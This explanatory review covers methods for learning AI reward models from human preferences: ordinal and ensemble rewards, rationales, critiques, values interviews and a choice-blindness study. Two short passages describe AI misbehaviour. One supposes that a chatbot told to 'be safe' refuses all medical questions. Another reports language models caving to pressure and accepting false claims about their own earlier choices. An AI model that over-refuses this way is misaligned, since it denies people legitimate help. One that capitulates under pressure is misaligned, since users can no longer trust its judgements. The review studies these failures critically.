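*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) describes the ordinal probabilistic reward model, which learns a distribution of scores from comparisons without adding an output layer. The method prompts a language model to score a response from 1 to 9, takes the probability that the model gives to each digit as its next word, and rescales the nine probabilities to add up to 1. Training raises the probability that a score drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. The final reward is the average of the distribution.

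When every label for a pair agrees, this training pushes the winner's score towards 9 and the loser's towards 1. The scores spread out when labels conflict, but the labels don't show which response caused the conflict. Suppose B beats A 60% of the time. The model can fit this perfectly by always scoring A at 5, and scoring B at 9 with probability 0.6 and at 1 with probability 0.4. It can fit just as well by always scoring B at 5, and scoring A at 1 with probability 0.6 and at 9 with probability 0.4. A cautious developer would pick the response with the fixed score, which is A in the first case and B in the second.

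A further training step, Region Flooding Tuning, adds a label of good, normal or bad to each response. Good responses should score from 7 to 9, normal ones from 4 to 6 and bad ones from 1 to 3. For general data, GPT-4o supplied the ratings used for these labels, and the researchers corrected them by hand where a task had a checkable answer.

The 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 130,000 comparisons, averaged 74.2% on four tests of reward models. GPT-4o, the best of the older models compared, averaged 71.3%. A fairer comparison is with the same base model trained using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which scored 1.1 to 2.1% lower on each test. With the quality labels, the overall average was about the same, at 73.9%.

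The quality labels helped more with calibration, which measures whether a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 26.7% for the untrained model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% with the quality labels. But this test gives each response a single correct label of good, normal or bad, so it doesn't measure whether a response that 60% of people like gets a distribution that reflects that split.

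The paper says its distributions can capture disagreement between annotators, but it means only cases where annotators prefer the same response and disagree about how much better it is. The researchers removed the rare pairs whose quality labels contradicted the recorded preference, treating them as errors. The experiments therefore give little evidence about people who would prefer different responses.

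### Ensembles that match the vote

Halpern and colleagues use several ordinary reward models, each with a weight, to represent disagreement among annotators. They call the ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer B to A, models with 60% of the weight should score B higher. An ensemble that ranks options only when its members are unanimous would leave this pair unranked, whereas a calibrated one records the 60–40 split.

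The ensemble doesn't need a model for every annotator. If a developer could draw 25 annotators at random and copy each one's preferences exactly, the typical error in the predicted share would be at most 10 percentage points, however large the population. Nobody can observe complete preferences, however, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt and with every share known. They use an approximate method instead:

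1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who chose each response.
2. Train another model on the errors that remain.
3. Adjust the weights of all the models to reduce the total error, then repeat from the second step.

The experiments used ensembles of eight models on four data sets with several judgements per pair. In one of them, PersonalLLM, the judgements come from ten reward models rather than from people.

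| Data set | Pairs | Judgements per pair | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

On all four, ensembles of two to four models predicted the shares for new prompts better than any single reward model could, and the gains levelled off at about six models. The models in an ensemble also ranked responses differently from one another.

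The comparison makes a single reward model easier to beat by counting it as predicting that 100% of people will choose the higher-scoring response, although a Bradley-Terry score can predict 60%. Guessing 50% for every pair would also be a strong competitor. If a majority of size m prefers one response, the squared error is (1 − m)² for the single model and (m − 0.5)² for the guess, so the first is larger by 0.75 − m. On the averages in the table, the guess would beat the best single model by 0.12 on MultiPref, roughly match it on PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2, and lose by 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR. Two models with equal weights and opposite rankings would also predict 50% for every pair. The Reddit result is therefore better evidence for the method than the MultiPref result, and a comparison with Bradley-Terry probabilities would be better evidence than either.

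### Three sources of spread

A wide distribution of scores can have three causes, which call for different responses. A developer might ask the user when people firmly disagree, accept either answer when a single person wavers, and collect more labels when the model has had too little training data.

| Method | People differ | One person wavers | Too little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Widens the spread | Widens the spread | Not modelled |
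| Quantile regression | Widens the spread | Widens the spread | Not modelled |
| Ordinal probabilistic model | Widens the spread | Widens the spread | Also read from the spread |
| Calibrated ensemble | Splits the weights | Splits the weights, as if people differed | Not modelled |

None of these methods fully separates uncertainty from limited data, a person's random errors, and differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues exclude the uncertainty that comes from limited data, and their distributions can stay wide even with infinitely many labels. But they count both random errors and differences between people as hidden context. The ordinal paper treats the spread as both the model's confidence and a sign of disagreement, so a developer can't tell which it reflects. Halpern and colleagues assume that each annotator has a fixed preference on every pair, so in their ensemble one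 person's wavering looks like a difference in taste between people.

Asking more people to judge a pair once each doesn't distinguish firm disagreement from wavering. Suppose 60% of judgements favour B. Two annotators picked at random will agree 52% of the time, whether 60% of annotators always choose B and the rest never do, or every annotator wavers and chooses B 60% of the time. Asking the same people again separates the two cases. Annotators with firm preferences will always repeat their choice, while waverers will repeat it only 52% of the time, as long as they don't remember their first answer.

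An ensemble of reward models, each trained on a different sample of the labels, can reveal a shortage of data because their predictions will differ. If the models all predict the same wide distribution for a response, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to narrow it.

### The cost of repeated labels

Measuring the split on one pair accurately takes many annotators. If the true share for B is 60%, the share among four annotators will typically be off by 24 percentage points. Reducing that error to 5 points requires 96 annotators. On a fixed budget, a developer who collects more judgements per pair can cover fewer pairs.

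Training doesn't require an accurate share for every pair. Halpern and colleagues prove that the noise from having few annotators adds the same amount, on average, to every ensemble's error, so the ensemble that looks best on enough noisy data should also be close to the best in reality. By the same argument, even one label per pair could be enough, but the developer then couldn't tell how much of the remaining error was noise. Two labels on a sample of pairs would give an estimate, because the noise depends on how often two annotators disagree.

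The methods also differ in how much computation they need. The Gaussian version only adds a second output to an ordinary reward model. A calibrated ensemble of eight models takes eight training runs, and Halpern and colleagues propose tuning a separate language model on each reward.

### Turning a distribution back into a decision

A chatbot still has to choose a response, and the distributions of A and B don't determine which one.

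| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 5 | 5.4 | B |
| Share of people who prefer it | 40% | 60% | B |
| 10% quantile | 5 | 0 | A |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 5 | 1.0 | A |

Choosing by the 10% quantile protects people who would get nothing from B, but a majority miss out on a 4-point gain. Whether this tradeoff is right depends on the stakes, and more preference data on A and B won't settle it. It seems reasonable for medical advice and excessive for a joke.

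Some cautious rules are hard to defend on any view. Suppose response C is worth 5 to 60% of people and 9 to the other 40%. Nobody likes C less than they like A, but C's average is 6.6 and its standard deviation is 1.96, so a rule that subtracts one standard deviation scores it 4.64 and picks A. The rule penalises C for pleasing some people more than others. Using the 10% quantile of C's true distribution avoids this penalty, because that quantile is 5, the same as A's. But in the Gaussian model a low quantile is just the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so it penalises C in the same way. The ordinal paper suggests subtracting a penalty for variance or a similar measure, but leaves this to future work.

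Halpern and colleagues also describe ways to avoid choosing one response for everyone. A system could show several responses, merge them into one, sample a model according to the weights, or pick the model that best matches a preference the user has stated. Sampling between A and B gives everyone a 60% chance of getting B, whether or not they like it. The average value is 5.24, which is lower than if everyone got B, but the share of people who get nothing falls from 40% to 24%.

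If the people who like B get B and everyone else gets A, the average value rises to 7.4 and nobody gets less than 5. The distribution doesn't show which group a user belongs to, so the system has to find out, but a wide spread can at least indicate when asking the user might be worthwhile. Asking will help much less if the spread comes from people who waver, because their answer may not predict which response they will like.

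## Written reasons: rationales, critiques and interviews

A wide distribution of scores shows that people disagree about a response, but not what they disagree about. To find out, a developer can ask annotators to name the quality that decided a choice, explain the choice in a sentence or two, write a critique of a response, or take part in an interview about what matters in similar situations. Each format demands more of the annotator than the one before, and each is used differently in training.

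### Naming the decisive feature

The smallest addition to a comparison is to ask people which features mattered to their choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a mushroom-picking game. A label shows which mushroom someone prefers, but not whether they chose it for its taste, as a chef might, or for its looks, as a collector might.

Each mushroom has six features, such as colour, shape and smell, and its reward is a weighted sum of rewards for those features. The method uses two kinds of extra information:

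1. Participants compare the mushrooms feature by feature, for example by choosing the better colour. Training then minimises a weighted average of the Bradley-Terry loss on whole mushrooms and the same loss on separate features. Equal weights worked best.
2. Participants describe in words which features mattered. The method assumes that anything they leave out made no difference, so it swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeps the label.

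If a participant names only colour, and the mushrooms also differ in the other five features, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of those five. One answer therefore produces 32 labelled pairs.

Swapping can create the varied pairs that resolved the earlier example about accuracy and length, without new choices from annotators. If annotators say they chose based on accuracy, the method swaps the lengths and copies the labels to the new pairs. The more accurate response then has the same 88% win rate when it is shorter, so length gets no weight.

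However, annotators may not mention everything that mattered. Suppose the true weights are 1.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for length, and annotators mention only accuracy because it mattered more. They would choose the short, accurate response 73% of the time, but the copied labels have them choosing it 88% of the time, and the model learns a weight of zero for length. Peng and colleagues limit the risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair. They assume only that an unmentioned feature was unimportant in that comparison.

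The study tested the method on 36 paid participants, 12 for each of three formats. Each participant answered 30 questions. Reward models trained on choices, feature comparisons and descriptions together were more accurate than models trained on choices alone, especially when only one of the six features affected the reward. Participants who gave all three kinds of answer did not take significantly longer than those who only chose, but participants who compared features without describing them did, although they had less to do. With 12 people per group, the differences in time may reflect who happened to be in each group more than the formats.

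The researchers also gave participants the reward function and taught them to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from it. The study therefore shows that people can describe a rule they have just learned, which is easier than identifying the reasons behind their own preferences.

Swapping is also harder with text, because a response has no separate setting for tone or toxicity. A developer could have a language model rewrite a response to change one feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and flattery, but someone would have to check that nothing else changed.

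### Rationales written by a language model

An annotator who writes a rationale can mention reasons that nobody thought to put on a list of features. Human annotators are expensive, so Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) had language models write the rationales in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. They showed the model a prompt, two responses and the preference label, and asked why the preferred response was better.

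They then added a term to the loss of direct preference optimization. For one labelled pair, the new loss is

−log σ(score gap) − γ · log π(rationale | prompt, both responses, label)

The first term is the usual one, with the score gap computed from the language model's own probabilities. The second is small when the language model π is likely to write the given rationale when asked to explain the label. γ sets how much the rationale counts. Users of the finished model never see a rationale, so any benefit comes from how learning to explain preferences changes the network that also writes the responses.

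The main experiment trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023, on up to 12,000 pairs from a public data set called Orca. GPT-4o compared the trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. With labels alone, the win rate levelled off at about 60% after 9,000 pairs. With rationales, it reached 60% after 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%.

Rationales have to match the pairs they explain. When Just and colleagues shuffled rationales between pairs, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the correct ones. A model trained on rationales with their meanings reversed won 10%. The shuffling result shows that bad rationales do great damage, but not how much good ones help, since training a model to write irrelevant text could harm it in other ways.

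These rationales contain no information about why any annotator made a choice. The language model was given only the prompt, the responses and the label, so it would have written the same rationale if the annotator had chosen for a different reason. In the accuracy-and-length example, it would have to guess which quality mattered. The guess may be good, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about what makes answers useful. But then the improvement comes from that general training, and developers learn nothing new about what these particular annotators valued.

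Training with rationales shortened the average response by 82% on Orca and 37% on UltraFeedback, compared with training on labels alone. Just and colleagues observe that responses became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. In UltraFeedback, however, the chosen responses were longer on average than the rejected ones. The rationales may have corrected an exaggerated preference for length, or they may have replaced the annotators' preferences with the language model's. Nobody asked the annotators, so we can't tell which happened.

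Just and colleagues also argue from theory that rationales reduce the amount of data needed. They derive an upper limit on the difference between a model's error on training data and on new data, and show that the limit is lower when rationales predict the label and contain little other information. A lower limit makes it plausible that less data is needed, but the actual error could still be the same with or without rationales.

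### Critiques and edits written by people

A critique describes what is right and wrong with one response, and an edit fixes the problems. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques and edits from more than 7,000 annotators, who were not allowed to use language models.

Three to five annotators each wrote a critique of 50 to 250 words for every response, beginning with an overall verdict such as "The response is mostly helpful". The researchers kept the three critiques of each response whose verdicts agreed most closely. Other annotators then edited some of the responses to follow the critiques. Responses that most annotators had found perfect were left out of this step because they needed no edit, as were those found not helpful at all, because they needed rewriting from scratch. The final data include critiques of 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461.

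The researchers trained one model to imitate the critiques and another to imitate the edits. When a user sends a prompt, a third model drafts a response, the critic comments on it, and the editor revises the draft. The critiques therefore stay in words and guide one particular answer, instead of changing how all answers are scored.

The next table separates the effect of critiques from the effect of editing. All three rows start from drafts by the same model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B.

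| | AlpacaEval (easiest prompts) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (hardest prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Editor trained without critiques | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Editor trained with critiques | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |

On easy prompts, most of the benefit came from a second attempt, and critiques made the result slightly worse. On hard prompts, the editor improved the draft only if it had critiques. Wang and colleagues conclude that critiques help most on difficult tasks. That is plausible, but the margins of error on Arena-Hard are about ±1.5 points, so the 1.9-point difference between the two editors could be due to chance.

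A small test with human annotators gave similar results. They compared the original model with a larger version of the system, which produced several drafts and many critiques of each. On 44 usable prompts, they preferred the system 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the two about the same 21 times. If neither were better, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

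The experiment also indicates how critiques modelled on people's differ from an ordinary language model's. When the researchers prompted the drafting model to critique and edit its own work, its critiques were four to five times as long as the trained critic's and often included requests for more detail. Responses grew to an average of 3,587 characters, compared with 2,614 for the trained critic and editor. They scored 84.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 87.0 for the trained pair after the editor had a further stage of training. A developer who replaces human critiques with a model's may therefore introduce that model's bias towards longer answers.

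Even the trained critic often only described the response, so the researchers generated 16 critiques to obtain about four that proposed an improvement. They found these by counting words such as "however", "lack" and "improve".

### Interviews about what matters

An interviewer can ask about standards that apply to more than one choice. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot built on GPT-4 asks people what an AI system should consider when it answers a difficult request. One request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework.

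People often begin with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot then asks what they pay attention to when they make such choices, what good thing the rule protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. It also tries to leave out criteria that are only a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but values it as a place where the two can talk intimately.

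The result is a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant can edit. Cards can show when people mean different things by the same word. For example, one person who values honesty may attend to how strong the evidence for a claim is, while another attends to how a listener could misunderstand it.

Participants then compare values by reading short stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another. They judge whether that person became wiser. A value counts as wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. When most participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow between the two values and record the context in which it applies. The resulting network is the moral graph. The researchers find the leading values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages,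 which also counts indirect support. If participants judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the support for A over B also raises D's score.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people, chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median session took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, including many who had started with a slogan.

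People may feel well represented by a well-phrased card that is only roughly right, so feeling well represented doesn't show that the card is accurate. Participants picked cards written for their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards written for other scenarios 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but cards vague enough to suit any situation would produce the same figures.

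The paper concentrates on collecting and reconciling values and leaves the training algorithm to future work. As a demonstration, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to find the cards whose context matched a conversation and to base its reply on them. This kind of interview doesn't explain existing comparison labels, because participants never choose between two responses.

### Time and data saved

The experiment with Orca gives the clearest estimate of how much data reasons can save. If 3,000 pairs with rationales are as useful as 9,000 without, a developer can afford to spend up to three times as much on each pair. An annotator who takes one minute to choose would have two more minutes to write the rationale. But the rationales in the experiment took no annotator time, and the saving may not be the same for rationales written by people.

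Human critiques would probably exceed that allowance. In HelpSteer3 they averaged 438 characters, or roughly 75 words. At 40 words a minute, typing three critiques for each of two responses would take about 11 minutes. That excludes the time spent reading the responses, checking facts, editing, and writing critiques that the researchers later discarded. By contrast, the annotators who stated their willingness to pay thought that doing so added very little time to each label.

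The 500 interviews covered three requests and took roughly 125 hours, assuming each lasted the median time. In the same time, people could produce 7,500 comparison labels at one minute each. If the cards apply to other situations, the interview time per situation falls, so the ambiguous 38% result matters for the method's efficiency as well as its validity.

### When people explain choices they did not make

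Written reasons are worth collecting only if they are reliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested their reliability in preference annotation. Fifty online workers each chose between two AI responses on 20 prompts. For half of the prompts, a new page then showed them one response, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. On four of these ten pages, the response shown was actually the one they had rejected.

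Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. The justifications fell into these groups:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Pointed out that this was not their choice | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had rejected | 21.0% |
| Gave only general praise | 35.5% |

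In one case, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the response they had rejected, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information" and cited a detail that appeared only in that response.

The method is adapted from an experiment that Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. As Wu recounts, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped some of the choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring faces they had turned down.

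Wu's study shows that a fluent, specific justification is poor evidence of why someone chose. Justifications for undetected swaps were no different from genuine ones in length or timing, so a developer couldn't have used either to filter them out. But these experiments don't show that most ordinary rationales are false. Wu's participants were working from memory and could see only one response, whereas a developer can keep both responses and the label on the screen. Some participants may also have noticed a swap but not wanted to object, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation during or after the task. Language models classified the justifications, though someone checked the results by hand.

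An older experiment is closer to ordinary annotation because nobody misled the participants about their choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that people had compared four identical pairs of stockings and chosen the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position, and they described differences in quality that did not exist. If an annotator tends to pick the response on the left, their written rationale would probably leave that out too.

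Language models are not a dependable substitute. Wu asked 15 models from 2025 or earlier to choose between responses, then calmly told them they had made the opposite choice. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time. Some of the models that rarely accepted it seem to have relied on rereading their earlier explanation. When DeepSeek-R1 gave only its choice, without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter applied mild pressure, claiming only that the other response was much better, the median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time.

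### Causes and standards

An annotator who writes "I preferred this answer because it is accurate" can be reporting what caused the choice or expressing a standard they think answers should meet. The stockings experiment shows that such reports can be wrong about causes, but the participants may still have sincerely thought that good stockings should be well made.

To predict an annotator's next choice, a developer needs to know what caused the earlier ones. If the annotator chose a response because of its position or its flattery, the model will learn the wrong cause from a rationale about accuracy. The standard given in the rationale is more useful than the causes for deciding how a chatbot should behave, even if the annotator failed to follow it.

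The Lucifer case shows how a standard can be useful even when someone has misapplied it. The participant praised a response for its accuracy, although it contained a factual error. The justification is worthless as an explanation of the original choice, because it describes the other response. But accuracy is a sensible standard, and a fact-checker could use it to find that the response falls short. Similarly, an annotator swayed by flattery may write that an answer was accurate without noticing the flattery. Checking whether the answer is accurate can expose a bad label.

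The psychological evidence still gives some grounds for doubting standards. People may adopt a standard because a page attributes it to them, and such a standard is not a good guide to what they value. Wu cites a version of the swapping experiment on moral attitudes, in which people detected only 33 to 50% of the changes and defended the opposite of positions they had just stated. In another study, secretly reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote.

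This is a particular problem for interviews in which a chatbot writes the summary. Participants who approve a values card are accepting words that GPT-4 presented as theirs, much as in the swapping experiments. They can edit the card, and they have just discussed the subject, so they should be harder to mislead. Researchers could test this directly by showing some participants a card that omits or reverses one of their points and counting how many object. It would also help to ask people again a few weeks later, without reminding them what they said.

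### From text back to a score

A written reason can improve a model's scalar rewards even though the rewards don't include the reason. In the accuracy-and-length example, learning that accuracy decided the choice moves the weight on length to 0, so the model scores every later response more accurately. That may be all a developer needs to predict overall preferences.

Reducing written reasons to one number loses more when the reasons were meant to guide a revision, because a single number, like the total of several ratings, doesn't show what needs fixing. The number also leaves out any remarks about whom the answer suits or how hard the choice was.

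Even the critique-and-edit system relies on scores at some points. After its first round of training, the editor returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, however clear the critiques were. Wang and colleagues fixed this with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained to prefer edits that followed the critiques over edits that ignored them and over unchanged drafts. The larger version of the system produces several revised responses and uses another model to pick the best. The critiques influence the revisions but play no direct part in the final selection.

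The moral graph also gives each value a single score, using PageRank. But the score only determines which cards are used, and the text of the winning cards is still available to the chatbot when it writes its answer.

### The ambiguity of free text

Keeping reasons as text leaves their meaning open. Edelman and colleagues make this objection to developers who state values in ordinary language, such as in a list of principles for a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply the answers so the student passes, refuse so the student learns, or explain the concepts without solving the problems. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which is right. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong can cause new problems, such as making the chatbot refuse all medical questions.

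Their argument is about general principles. A rationale is less ambiguous because it is about a particular pair. If an annotator writes "more helpful" after choosing an explanation over a list of exam answers, the two responses show what the annotator meant by "helpful". But the ambiguity returns when a model applies the rationale to other responses. For example, "more concise" may be a good reason to prefer an answer about opening hours but a bad reason to prefer a tutorial. The generic praise in more than a third of the swapped trials would not help in either case.

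Edelman and colleagues recommend giving values a fixed structure and offer Moral Graph Elicitation as an example. Its cards list what to pay attention to, which is more specific than "honesty". But a language model still has to interpret the text and decide what counts as, say, an opportunity to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge, so Klingefjord and colleagues' claim that such items are never ambiguous seems too strong.

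They also warn that in a long dialogue with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell which preferences a user would have reported unprompted and which the system suggested and the user accepted. This objection applies to the interviews in Moral Graph Elicitation, which collects values through such a dialogue. Publishing the transcripts would let others check whether each item on a card came from the participant or from GPT-4.
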